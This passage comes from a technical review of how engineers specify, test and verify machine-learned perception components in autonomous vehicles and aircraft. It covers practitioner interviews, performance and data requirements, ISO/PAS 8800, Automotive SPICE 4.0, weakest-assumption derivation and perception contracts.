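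Retraining makes any description harder to keep up to date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use the term "semantic drift" for a growing mismatch between the documented requirements and what the model has learned to do. Updates can also arrive faster than teams can verify them. One machine learning engineer said the main requirement for a new version is that any regression is justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. Under this policy, a team may knowingly release a model that does worse on some images even though no requirement has changed.

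A programmer who edits a condition in conventional software usually knows which sentence in the specification it implements, and traceability links connect that sentence to the tests. Retraining can change millions of weights at once, and no link connects a weight to a sentence. However, a car maker can freeze the weights before release, which fixes the behaviour until the next update. Retraining therefore adds to the work of maintaining a text but does not explain why nobody can write one. The evidence for semantic drift also consists of interviews, and Saeeda and Abraham leave measuring it to future work.

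### What practitioners reported

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Swedish car industry was coping with these problems. Between December 2021 and April 2022, the researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from three car makers, a supplier and a data annotation company. The participants included product owners, system architects, test engineers and data scientists. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and then discussed the findings with practitioners in a workshop.

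All seven groups brought up how requirements are broken down. One participant rejected the V-model route outright, saying "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". They expected to start from a rough set of requirements and discover the rest through road tests. The remark concerns the whole vehicle, and others in the study disagreed with it in practice. One described starting from a top-level requirement, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and dividing it among the parts of a functional architecture. Another said that classical methods still worked for the rest of the system but were hard to follow for the learned part. Habibullah and colleagues take a similar view, that the usual methods work down to a certain point but the step to the learned component is especially difficult.

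That step leads to requirements on data. One engineer could estimate from a function how accurate perception had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to label the training images, because this depended on how the developers' software used them. An image quality specialist could set measurable limits for sharpness but found no simple relationship between sharpness and the model's performance. Someone else asked how to measure whether a data set contained enough variety of children. One participant recalled clients who set a clear requirement for precision but then sent data that made it impossible to meet.

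Annotators can understand the words in a specification and still apply them inconsistently, so the difficulty is not limited to translating words into pixels. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) analysed the same interviews for data and annotation in *Automotive Perception Software Development*. One interviewee reported that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same specification differently, so the same type of object was classed differently from one image to the next. This caused bigger problems than boxes that were two pixels off. In the analysis by Habibullah and colleagues, a participant described labelling whether other vehicles are in "our lane", and asked which lane that is while the car is changing lanes or when the road has double lines.

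Seven of the 19 participants talked about traceability. When a function missed its target, they found it hard to identify the module responsible, because a module might work well alone but behave strangely when combined with another. They also wanted links to data sets, models and scenarios, as well as the usual links between requirements and code. One supplier received high-level requests never to miss a single pedestrian and had to turn them into something feasible for each component.

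These interviews are more than four years old, but later studies found many of the same difficulties. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. By then, companies kept their annotation guidelines under version control and measured how often annotators agreed. Even so, guidelines could leave open whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. One quality expert considered unambiguous annotation requirements impossible because the images themselves are ambiguous. A data scientist saw a contradiction between keeping guidelines concise and covering every detail. Guidelines also changed mid-project, and annotators then had to correct finished batches.

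The people Jakobsson and Rohacova interviewed still wrote their requirements in natural language and valued its flexibility. The study also found that the industry lacks standards for learned perception. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 papers published up to July 2023 and found specification among the most common challenges for AI systems in general.

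Researchers in Gothenburg ran or supervised all four interview projects on cars, with overlapping teams, and drew largely on Swedish industry, so the projects do not independently confirm each other. The projects document well what the interviewed engineers find difficult, but they cannot show how common those difficulties are elsewhere.

### Requirements that cover part of the behaviour

Salay and Czarnecki do not conclude that engineers should give up on text. They would replace the demand for a complete specification with a demand for the strongest partial one that engineers can find, together with requirements on the data set. In their notation, a model is a function F that turns an image I into an output F(I). A specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition:

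for all I: if I satisfies *pre*, then (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial one may allow several, but it still covers every image that satisfies the precondition, including images nobody has taken yet.

The formula with the legs and arms is a sufficient condition, so anything that satisfies it is very likely a pedestrian. It misses people in wheelchairs and people whose heads are hidden, and a mannequin in a shop window satisfies it. Salay and Czarnecki's necessary condition is simply that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall. If the model reports a pedestrian 3 m tall, something is almost certainly wrong, and a monitoring program can detect this from the object list alone. One of Jakobsson and Rohacova's interviewees described a similar rule that defined a person by a minimum and a maximum size. Such requirements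 avoid the grounding problem because they refer only to the interface. But they can only be used to detect implausible reports, because a pedestrian missing from the list violates none of them.

Requirements can also relate two images to each other. An invariant is a change g to the image that should leave the output the same, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a classifier that answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" should give the same answer after the whole picture is shifted one pixel to the right. This requirement does not need a definition of a pedestrian, but it cannot hold for all images, because after 1,920 such shifts the pedestrian has left the picture and the classifier would still have to report one. Engineers have to add "as long as the pedestrian remains visible", which again requires a definition of "pedestrian". They can still use the invariant for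 small shifts of images that someone has already labelled.

Salay and Czarnecki counted the methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighting each by the strength of its recommendation. By this measure, 97% of the testing methods apply to a component that has a specification, even if people cannot interpret its inner workings, but only 52% apply to an interpretable component without one. The figure for a partial specification presumably falls somewhere in between, depending on how much it covers. A specification helps less with verification methods such as inspection, because only 26% of them apply to a component that nobody can interpret.

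Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, warn that traditional approaches may not suit machine learning well, but they treat well-specified safety requirements as a condition for using it safely. Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025), in *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, worked on specifying such requirements for an automotive perception component.

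### Training data as the specification

If a model learns what a pedestrian is from examples, those examples can also be regarded as the specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses a written definition of a pedestrian that excludes wheelchair users, and concludes that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function and that the training data set is therefore part of the system specification. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes a data set as, to some extent, the high-level specification in the form of a list of inputs with their correct outputs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further, saying that most, if not all, low-level functional requirements come from the training data and learning parameters.

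If the training data is treated as the specification, it must meet the standards that apply to written requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency, and someone has to validate each pair of image and label before training. Labels also ground the specification by connecting the word "pedestrian" directly to pixels, so a labelled photograph of a wheelchair user makes wheelchair users part of the specification.

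A data set's main weakness is that it is finite. Salay and Czarnecki reject it as a substitute for a specification because it is necessarily incomplete and may not represent the images the car will encounter. In their notation, the precondition would be "the image is in the data set" and the postcondition "the output matches the label". A network could satisfy this by memorising the labels, and its outputs for all other images would be unconstrained, so two networks that satisfy it could disagree about the next pedestrian on the road. More images reduce the problem, but dangerous situations are often rare, and road conditions can change after data collection. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* considered it unlikely that more or better training data alone could reduce error rates enough for functions with a high safety level.

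Labels in the data set can also be wrong. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) describes how annotation errors pass from the data through the model into the system's decisions. If the data set were the whole specification, a model that had learned from faulty labels to ignore construction workers would meet it. To call those labels faulty, engineers need a definition of "pedestrian" that does not come from the data set.

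## What do engineers and standards specify instead of the model's behaviour?

Engineers who cannot write a rule for recognising pedestrians can still specify how often the model must be right, which data it must learn from and what its developers must document. Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay (2023), in *DL-SPICE*, drew up a template for such texts at USCAR, the joint research organisation of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. The template's sample specification for a forward-facing windscreen camera contains these requirements:

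- The component detects and classifies stationary and moving cars and trucks at up to 100 m, on highways and local roads, in all weather.
- The illumination is at least 0.1 lux, roughly the light of a full moon.
- Motion blur stays below 20 pixels, and blur from poor focus below 10 pixels.
- The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher the less noise has altered the image, is at least 30 decibels.
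- The detector processes 10 images per second.

The limits on light and image quality are preconditions. A tester can check the light and the blur without knowing what the image shows. The signal-to-noise ratio is harder to check because it requires comparison with a clean original, and a camera on the road does not supply one. The postcondition, to detect and classify vehicles, does not specify a success rate, so a single missed truck would violate it if it were read literally. The template therefore has a separate entry for performance metrics and their target values.

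### Performance targets

A performance target limits how often the model may be wrong. Testers run the model on labelled images and match each object it detects to a labelled object, usually by how much their bounding boxes overlap. The common measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen value, such as 0.5.

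Suppose testers record ten hours of driving in town and pass 1,000 pedestrians. The model finds 950 of them and also reports 50 pedestrians who do not exist.

- **Recall** is the share of real pedestrians that the model found: 950/1,000 = 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's reports that were correct: 950/(950 + 50) = 95%.
- **False alarms per hour** are 50/10 = 5.

On a motorway, the same ten hours might include only ten pedestrians. If the model detects all ten and again raises 50 false alarms, its precision falls to 10/60, or 17%, even though the car would brake unnecessarily just as often as in town. A limit on unnecessary braking is therefore easier to express as a rate per hour than as a precision.

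Recall and false alarms need separate targets, because a model that never reports anything raises no false alarms. Both targets must apply at the same confidence threshold, the value below which the car ignores a report. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also some detections of real pedestrians. Mean average precision, which Li and colleagues list among the usual metrics, combines results over many thresholds. It is useful for comparing models during development, but a car may drive with only one of those thresholds.

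The text must also specify what counts as one case, because a recall of 95% per image does not determine how many people the model overlooks for the full 0.6 seconds allowed for perception in the braking example. At ten images per second, that time covers six images. A model that misses 5% of pedestrians in each image would miss the same person six times in a row only once in 64 million cases (0.05⁶) if its errors were independent. But consecutive images look almost alike, so a model that misses someone in one image will often miss them in the next.

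A good average can also come with very poor results in a small group. The 1,000 pedestrians in the example might divide like this:

| Group | Pedestrians | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Dusk | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

This model meets an overall recall target of 95% but misses four in ten pedestrians at dusk. Overall recall also depends on the share of pedestrians in each group. If 30% of the pedestrians appeared at dusk, the same model's overall recall would be 87%.

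Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found large differences of this kind in lidar detectors for cars. They used KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives. Before the detectors discarded uncertain reports, 34% of the reports on KITTI were wrong at near distance and 76% at far distance. On nuScenes, the shares were 19% at near distance and 51% at far distance, and 33% in clear weather and 42% in rain.

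Engineers can set a separate target for each combination of object class, distance and condition, so that good results in one group do not hide poor results in another. This soon requires a lot of data. Four classes, three distances, three levels of light and three kinds of weather make 108 groups. Showing a recall of 99% takes about 300 error-free cases per group, so the test set needs about 32,400 independent cases. Even then, a dusk group may include people in dark coats, whom the model detects less reliably and nobody thought to test separately. Engineers also need a basis for the target values, ideally what the vehicle needs to brake in time.

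### Does a target met in one condition hold in another?

The lidar study, published in October 2026, tested whether a detector that meets a target in one condition also meets it in another. Patel and Jung trained four networks separately for each detector. They measured uncertainty in two ways: by how much the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differed, and by how low the networks' confidence scores were for the car's presence. The detector discarded every report whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The target was a limit on the share of remaining reports that were wrong, averaged over frames (a frame is one lidar point cloud).

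The test had three steps:

1. On data from one condition, such as near distance, choose a threshold that keeps the share of wrong reports within the limit, with a statistical guarantee of 95%.
2. Apply the same threshold to data from another condition, such as far distance.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong reports there. If the whole interval lies within the limit, the target is "applicable" in the new condition. If the whole interval lies above the limit, it is "not applicable". Otherwise the result is "not determined".

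Patel and Jung compared near with far distances, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes, each with its own detector. They used target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added 5% and 10% to explore how the test behaves.

When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent observation, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen at near distance often failed at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather often failed in rain. In one example, the share of wrong reports rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A common quality score, which measures how well the uncertainty values separate right from wrong reports, went up slightly in rain and so did not reveal this problem. At the 1% limit, some thresholds still worked in the new condition, but they discarded at least 71% of the correct reports. Each discarded correct report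 is a real car that planning never receives, so Patel and Jung want a second target for missed objects.

However, the annotated frames in nuScenes are only half a second apart and show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording as one observation, only 5 of the 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. All five were "applicable" at the 10% limit. The reason is a minimum sample size. To show that an error share is below α with an error probability of δ, testers need at least

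n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent observations without a single error. For α = 1%, this means 299 recordings to choose the threshold (δ = 5%) and another 368 to test it (δ = 2.5%). For α = 0.1%, choosing the threshold alone takes 2,995. The part of nuScenes used for the study has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

The error rates may not apply to production cars. The nuScenes networks had about half the usual training and, with their results combined, found only 40% of the annotated cars. The rainy recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the extra errors. But the minimum sample size is the same for any detector, and engineers can calculate it before they record anything.

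After a "not applicable" result, the supplier can choose a separate threshold for rain, but the car then needs a reliable way to recognise rain. Alternatively, the car maker can exclude rain from the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere in the driving software.

### Data requirements

Performance targets lead to requirements on data, because testers can check a target for detecting pedestrians at dusk only if the test set includes enough of them. Under VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM v40* (2023), developers specify which characteristics the data must have, such as weather and street conditions, and how often each should occur. The ODD is the natural source for this list.

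*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral project Rabe presented in 2026, proposes a method for turning an ODD into data requirements. Engineers first describe the ODD in words, then divide it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and define the set of scenarios the vehicle may meet. They rule out implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway. Finally, they assign each image or recording to the scenarios it shows, remove data they do not need and collect what is missing. One of Rabe's attributes is a minimum illumination of 500 lux, which could become the following data requirement, where the other figures are illustrative:

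| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| ODD in words | The function works in daylight |
| Measurable attribute | Illumination of at least 500 lux |
| Ranges | 500–2,000 lux, 2,000–20,000 lux, over 20,000 lux |
| Data requirement | The test set contains at least 300 separately recorded pedestrian encounters in each range, each with a light measurement |
| Check | A program counts the encounters in each range and lists every range with fewer than 300 |

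A program can do this check without running the model, but only if someone measured the light during recording. Rabe wants to assess whether a data set covers the scenarios in the ODD, whether it has a minimum number of examples of each scenario, and whether the distribution of examples represents the ODD without bias. Rabe still has to test the method on established data sets, including KITTI and nuScenes, so nobody yet knows how much it improves a model.

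A test set with the same mix of cases as real traffic has to be very large to include the minimum number of each rare case. If one pedestrian encounter in a thousand involves a child at dusk in the rain, the set needs about 300,000 encounters to include 300 of these. Engineers can instead record rare cases on purpose and give them less weight when they calculate an overall average. Li and colleagues ask for enough examples in every group where the model has to perform well, but accept poor results for a group with few examples if nobody expects good performance there. They also ask for examples that could mislead the model, such as inflated plastic bags and banners with pictures of people.

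Annotation needs its own requirements. An illustrative one could read: "Annotators shall mark every person who appears at least 25 pixels tall, including wheelchair users and construction workers. In a random sample, a second annotator shall confirm at least 99.8% of the labels." The first sentence resolves some disagreements between annotators, and the second limits labelling errors. That limit must be much stricter than the model's target. If 1% of the "pedestrians" in a test set are figures on posters, a perfect model has a measured recall of only 99%, the same as a model that misses one real person in a hundred on a flawless test set.

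The lidar study had this problem too. KITTI leaves some image regions unannotated and treats vans as a separate class from cars, so a detection in such a region or on a van is not necessarily wrong. Patel and Jung therefore excluded 2,454 detections, though including them would not have changed any result that was the same across all five random splits of the data.

Coverage requirements apply only to attributes that somebody has listed. A data set can have enough pedestrians in every lighting range and still contain no wheelchair users if mobility aids are not on the list. Data requirements also do not specify the model's output on new images.

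### Human performance as the yardstick

Salay and Czarnecki's invariants require a model to give the same answer before and after an image is changed, as long as the pedestrian remains visible. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) determined that limit by measuring how much an image can be distorted before people recognise objects less reliably. They then required models to remain reliable within the same range.

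To compare different distortions, they defined a measure of visual change, Δᵥ. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus a standard score for how much visual information from the original remains. The paper defines two requirements for each type of distortion:

- **Correctness-preservation:** the model's accuracy on images with Δᵥ ≤ t_c must be at least as high as on the originals.
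- **Prediction-preservation:** for images with Δᵥ ≤ t_p, the model must give the same answer as for the original at least as often as it does when the change is very small.

The values t_c and t_p mark where people's accuracy or consistency drops significantly. Unlike testing correctness, testing prediction-preservation does not require labels, because the tester only compares the model's predictions with each other. A team can therefore run this test on any number of unlabelled road images.

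About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose whether it contained a car. The researchers used eight distortions, with 1,000 pairs of original and distorted images for each, and showed every image to five people. No one saw two versions of the same image. This produced 80,000 answers on images from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Some of the limits were:

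| Distortion | t_c (accuracy) | t_p (same answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People's accuracy held up to a contrast change of 0.77, but their answers to individual images became less consistent from 0.28. This can happen if new errors on some images balance out corrected ones on others, so accuracy alone would not show that the answers had changed.

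Hu and colleagues then tested 13 pre-trained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfall was small on ImageNet photographs, where ResNet50, a widely used network, had an accuracy of 99.6% on the originals and 99.1% with a tolerable amount of frost. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, one model dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Hu and colleagues were not surprised by the failures, because the models' training data had not covered the full range of image changes that people tolerate. They left open whether training on that full range would fix the problem.

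The two requirements are relative, so a poor model can meet them. In one example in the paper, a classifier recognises only a third of the original images and a third of the distorted ones, yet satisfies correctness-preservation. A specification therefore also needs an absolute target for recall.

The experiment also differs from driving, because participants decided between "car" and "no car" on single photographs, while a driver watches a continuous scene and has to judge distance as well. The distortions were image filters, and frost added by a program may differ from ice on a real lens. The limits also depend on the type of image. For frost, t_c was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a car maker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras. Human vision may be too low a standard at night, when drivers overlook pedestrians, and lidar has no obvious human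 equivalent to compare it with.

### What the standards require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour from systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", such as when a network works as built but misses a pedestrian. It concentrates on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. According to ISO's summary of the draft, it covers how to derive suitable safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures against failures, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument.

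ISO/PAS 8800 allows a model to meet its safety requirements in only part of its input space, the range of inputs it may receive. Patel and Jung report that developers must then identify this limitation and tell the team responsible for the surrounding system. For example, if a pedestrian detector meets its recall target in rain only up to 25 m, the braking team must know because it may need to limit the car's speed in rain. The document also describes nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence, the problem that left most of the lidar results undetermined.

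ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard but is quicker to publish. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026.

Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE added four processes for machine learning and one for managing its data. They form a separate branch of the V-model below the software requirements and software architecture:

| Conventional software | Learned component |
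|---|---|
| Detailed design describes how each unit behaves | ML requirements cover function, performance and data; ML architecture describes layers, pre- and postprocessing, and training settings |
| Programmers write the units | Developers train the model on data selected to match the data requirements |
| Unit verification checks the code against the detailed design | Testers run the model on data kept out of training and compare each output with an expected result |

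No document in the right-hand column describes which images should yield which outputs. VDA QMC notes that the model's description may not need to go down to single neurons. Correct behaviour appears only in the test data, as an expected result for each image, usually a label. Traceability links for a learned component therefore connect the data requirements to the training and test sets, rather than the detailed design to the code as in conventional software. If the minimum illumination changes from 500 to 100 lux, engineers can follow the links to the data sets they have to extend.

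The test plan groups images into "ML test scenarios", VDA QMC's term for combinations of data characteristics, such as sunny weather on a gravel road. An ML test scenario contains no events or expected vehicle behaviour, so it is neither a usage scenario nor a driving scenario. Developers test the model once after training and again after converting it to run on the car's computer. Li and colleagues explain that the second test matters because conversion can involve merging layers and storing numbers less precisely, which may change the model's outputs.

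*Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements* describes the new processes as a first baseline. Version 4.0 requires pass/fail criteria for conventional unit tests, but for the machine learning test plan it lists only criteria for starting and ending the tests. The April 2026 preview of version 4.1 keeps the four processes and adds pass/fail criteria to the test plan. VDA QMC sets no values for these criteria, so a team could follow every process and still release a pedestrian detector with a recall of 60%, if the team's requirements allowed it.

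## Can a requirement on perception be derived from a requirement on the vehicle?

Automotive SPICE leaves each team to set its own pass marks for a perception model, but a recall target of 95% or 99% means little until the team knows what the vehicle needs. Engineers can work this out without analyzing the network. The controller (here, all the software between perception and the actuators) is often conventional code, and equations of motion describe how the vehicle responds to it. Engineers can use the code and the equations to calculate which perception outputs keep the vehicle safe in a given situation. Those outputs become the requirement on the network.

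### Working backwards from the controller

Computer scientists call such a requirement a weakest precondition. It is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that still guarantees the desired result. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, apply the idea to perception, with automated emergency braking as their running example. Because the controller's input is the perception model's output, the controller's precondition becomes the model's postcondition. If S is the set of safe states and wp stands for the weakest precondition, the requirement is:

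for all x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

Suppose the controller brakes fully whenever the object list contains a pedestrian or cyclist in the lane less than 35 m ahead, and a pedestrian is standing 30 m ahead. The car brakes if the model reports a pedestrian at 30 m or a cyclist at 12 m, but not if it reports a pedestrian at 36 m or nothing. The weakest precondition therefore allows a wrong class and an 18 m underestimate of distance, but not a 6 m overestimate. A general accuracy score would rank the report of a pedestrian at 36 m above the report of a cyclist at 12 m.

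Which perception outputs are permitted depends on the true situation. An empty object list is safe on an empty road but may be unsafe on an occupied one. The formula has only one set of permitted outputs for all situations, so engineers need a separate set for each situation to use it.

A perception requirement derived from a vehicle requirement partly avoids the grounding problem. Its precondition is about the road and its postcondition is about the object list, so engineers can derive it without defining a pedestrian in pixels. Testers still have to know what was in front of the camera to check the model against it.

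A requirement derived from safety alone is also one-sided. A model that reports a pedestrian 5 m ahead in every image would satisfy it, because the car would never move. The vehicle requirement must also limit unnecessary braking, which leads to a second condition on perception.

When the controller changes, the old evidence about perception remains valid if every output that was safe with the old controller is also safe with the new one. *Safe AI* states this condition in reverse, which would allow a less tolerant controller. Rueß and Burton describe their proposal as initial ideas that still need testing on demanding real systems.

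### The taxiing aircraft

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derived a requirement on perception from the safety requirements for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it from a camera image. The controller then commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The safety requirements are that the aircraft stays within 8 m of the centre line and keeps its heading within 35 degrees of it.

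The method rests on a rule from assume-guarantee reasoning, a way of proving things about a system one part at a time. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the system also has property P. The rule is:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Here M₁ is the controller and the aircraft's motion, M₂ is the camera and the network, and P is the set of safety requirements. The first condition means that the aircraft is safe if the network's outputs satisfy A. The second means that the outputs do satisfy A, without further assumptions. Many assumptions would fulfil the first condition, including some that no network could meet. The *weakest* assumption excludes only behaviour that would make the system unsafe, so the camera and network satisfy it exactly when the whole system is safe.

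To compute it, the researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states connected by named events. In the coarsest version, the distance has three ranges (left, middle and right, with boundaries 2.7 m from the centre line) and so does the angle (pointing left, roughly straight and pointing right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees). The network thus has nine possible outputs. The researchers first confirmed that the aircraft meets both requirements with perfect perception, since otherwise the fault would lie in the controller. The algorithm then has five steps:

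1. Add an error state, which the model enters when the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Hide all events except the aircraft's true positions and the network's estimates.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the model can get from some state to the error without another estimate in between, treat that state as an error too.
3. Merge all states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If one of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
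4. Add a state for sequences that never occur in the model, and place no restriction on them.
5. Delete the error state and every transition into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

This assumption describes permitted *sequences* of outputs. Since testers often have only single images, a second algorithm extracts a local requirement for each true state, namely the set of estimates that do not lead straight to an error. In the three-by-three model, the local requirements are as follows, with mirror images for the other side:

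| True state of the aircraft | Safe commands | Permitted estimates, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight | Any | 9 |
| Middle, pointing right | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 |

In the last row, the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees further to the right. The network is allowed to report exactly that, or that the aircraft is on the right but roughly straight, or that it points right but is in the middle. The last two reports are wrong but harmless, because they make the controller turn left, as the correct report does. The other six estimates would send the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. A normal accuracy test would count all eight wrong estimates as equally bad.

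Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that a network that meets every local requirement also satisfies the weakest assumption. They suggest using these looser targets to train networks as well as to test them. Their industrial partner uses the results to help write requirements for the network.

The calculation stays manageable when the distance has more ranges. The angle kept its three ranges in all of these runs:

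| Possible outputs | States in controller and aircraft model | States in assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The assumption's size grows in proportion to the number of outputs, but the computing time grows much faster. Going from 153 to 303 outputs made the calculation take 28 times longer.

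The rule's second condition remains unproved. Proving it would have required a mathematical description of the camera, the light and the whole network, which the researchers considered infeasible. Instead, they used the assumption as a monitor, a small program that checks the network's outputs during operation and aborts the run at the first forbidden one. A taxiing aircraft has no independent source for its true position, so they calculated a second version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. The sizes in the table are for this version.

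A network that reports "middle, straight" for every image satisfies this version, because the modelled aircraft starts in the middle of the taxiway and, without wind or uneven tyres, rolls straight ahead forever. A real aircraft would drift, and the monitor would not detect that the camera image had frozen. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft's motion.

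The researchers then calculated how often the monitor would intervene. They ran the network on 11,108 images to estimate how often it confuses one range with another. The errors were large. In the published figures, when the aircraft was on the left side, the network placed it in the middle 68% of the time. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never broke either safety requirement. But the probability that the network violates the assumption at some point tended towards 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

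With any network that has a steady chance of error, the monitor becomes more likely to abort the longer the vehicle runs. If the chance of a forbidden output is 0.1% per step, the monitor has a 63% chance of aborting within 1,000 steps. Aborting is acceptable if the aircraft can stop on the taxiway, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot stop as easily.

### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption takes no account of what the real network can do, so it may ask for more than any network achieves. A perception contract uses data from the network as well. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that assigns a set of permitted outputs M(x) to each true state x and fulfils two conditions:

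- **Conformance:** in every state and environment under consideration, the real model's output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle meets its requirement even if perception returns an arbitrary value from M(x) at every step.

Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. If conformance and correctness both hold for every state the real system can reach, then the real system meets its requirement. In practice, engineers can begin with a rough overestimate of the reachable states, which avoids the apparent circularity of having to know those states before showing that the system is safe.

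*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same university, applied the idea to a simulated electric car that has to stay in its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software turns them into the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells and built a permitted set of perception outputs for each cell in two stages. First they collected at least 300 simulated images and used linear regression to find what the perception software typically reports for a given true position, including any systematic bias. They then centred a disc on this typical output and derived its radius from the safety requirement, taking the largest radius at which no output inside the disc would make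 the car's tracking error grow in the next step. Finally, a program verifier checked the controller's C code with the discs in place of the network.

With the finest division, more than 90% of the outputs on test images fell inside the disc in several cells, but hardly any did near the lane centre. The tracking error there is almost zero, so almost any wrong output increases it, and the disc's radius shrinks to zero. Hsieh and colleagues consider this gap less of a problem because the car is already in the middle of its lane. However, a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time there. A requirement that tolerates small errors near the centre would probably suit the method better than one that never lets the error grow.

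The researchers also warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the car is safe, because real journeys have a different mix of positions and conditions from the test images. They drew those images evenly from all positions in a cell and from a few simulated roads and lighting conditions.

Li, Yang and colleagues then searched for the conditions in which a contract exists. Their main case is a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 km away. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The environment has two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The algorithm learns a contract from sampled images and calculates every path the aircraft could take under it. If some paths leave the safe corridor, the algorithm splits the set of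 starting positions, removes the lighting conditions in which the network performs worst, and starts again.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a contract and a set of lighting conditions to go with it. In 30 simulated landings under these conditions, the aircraft always stayed in the corridor. It left the corridor in 8 of 10 landings under conditions the algorithm had removed. Some of the boundaries were unexpected. At certain sun angles, glare hid the key points in near-normal ambient light, but in dimmer light, sun from the same angles made the runway visible enough. Engineers could use these boundaries directly in the ODD, which would then exclude combinations of light and sun angle rather than whole ranges of either. In a second case, a drone flew through a series of gates in fog and changing light. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20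 under other conditions failed.

Correctness in these studies comes from calculation, but the evidence for conformance comes only from samples. To prove conformance, engineers would need to consider every image the camera could take in each state, and nobody has a formula for how lamps, lenses and wet asphalt produce pixels. The perception software for the landing is also far too large for current tools that verify neural networks. The researchers therefore measured the share of outputs inside the contract. With n independent samples, the true share is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

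measured share − √(−ln δ / 2n)

A margin of 1% with a δ of 0.1% requires about 34,500 samples. The researchers used 40,000 and measured a conformance of 92.4%.

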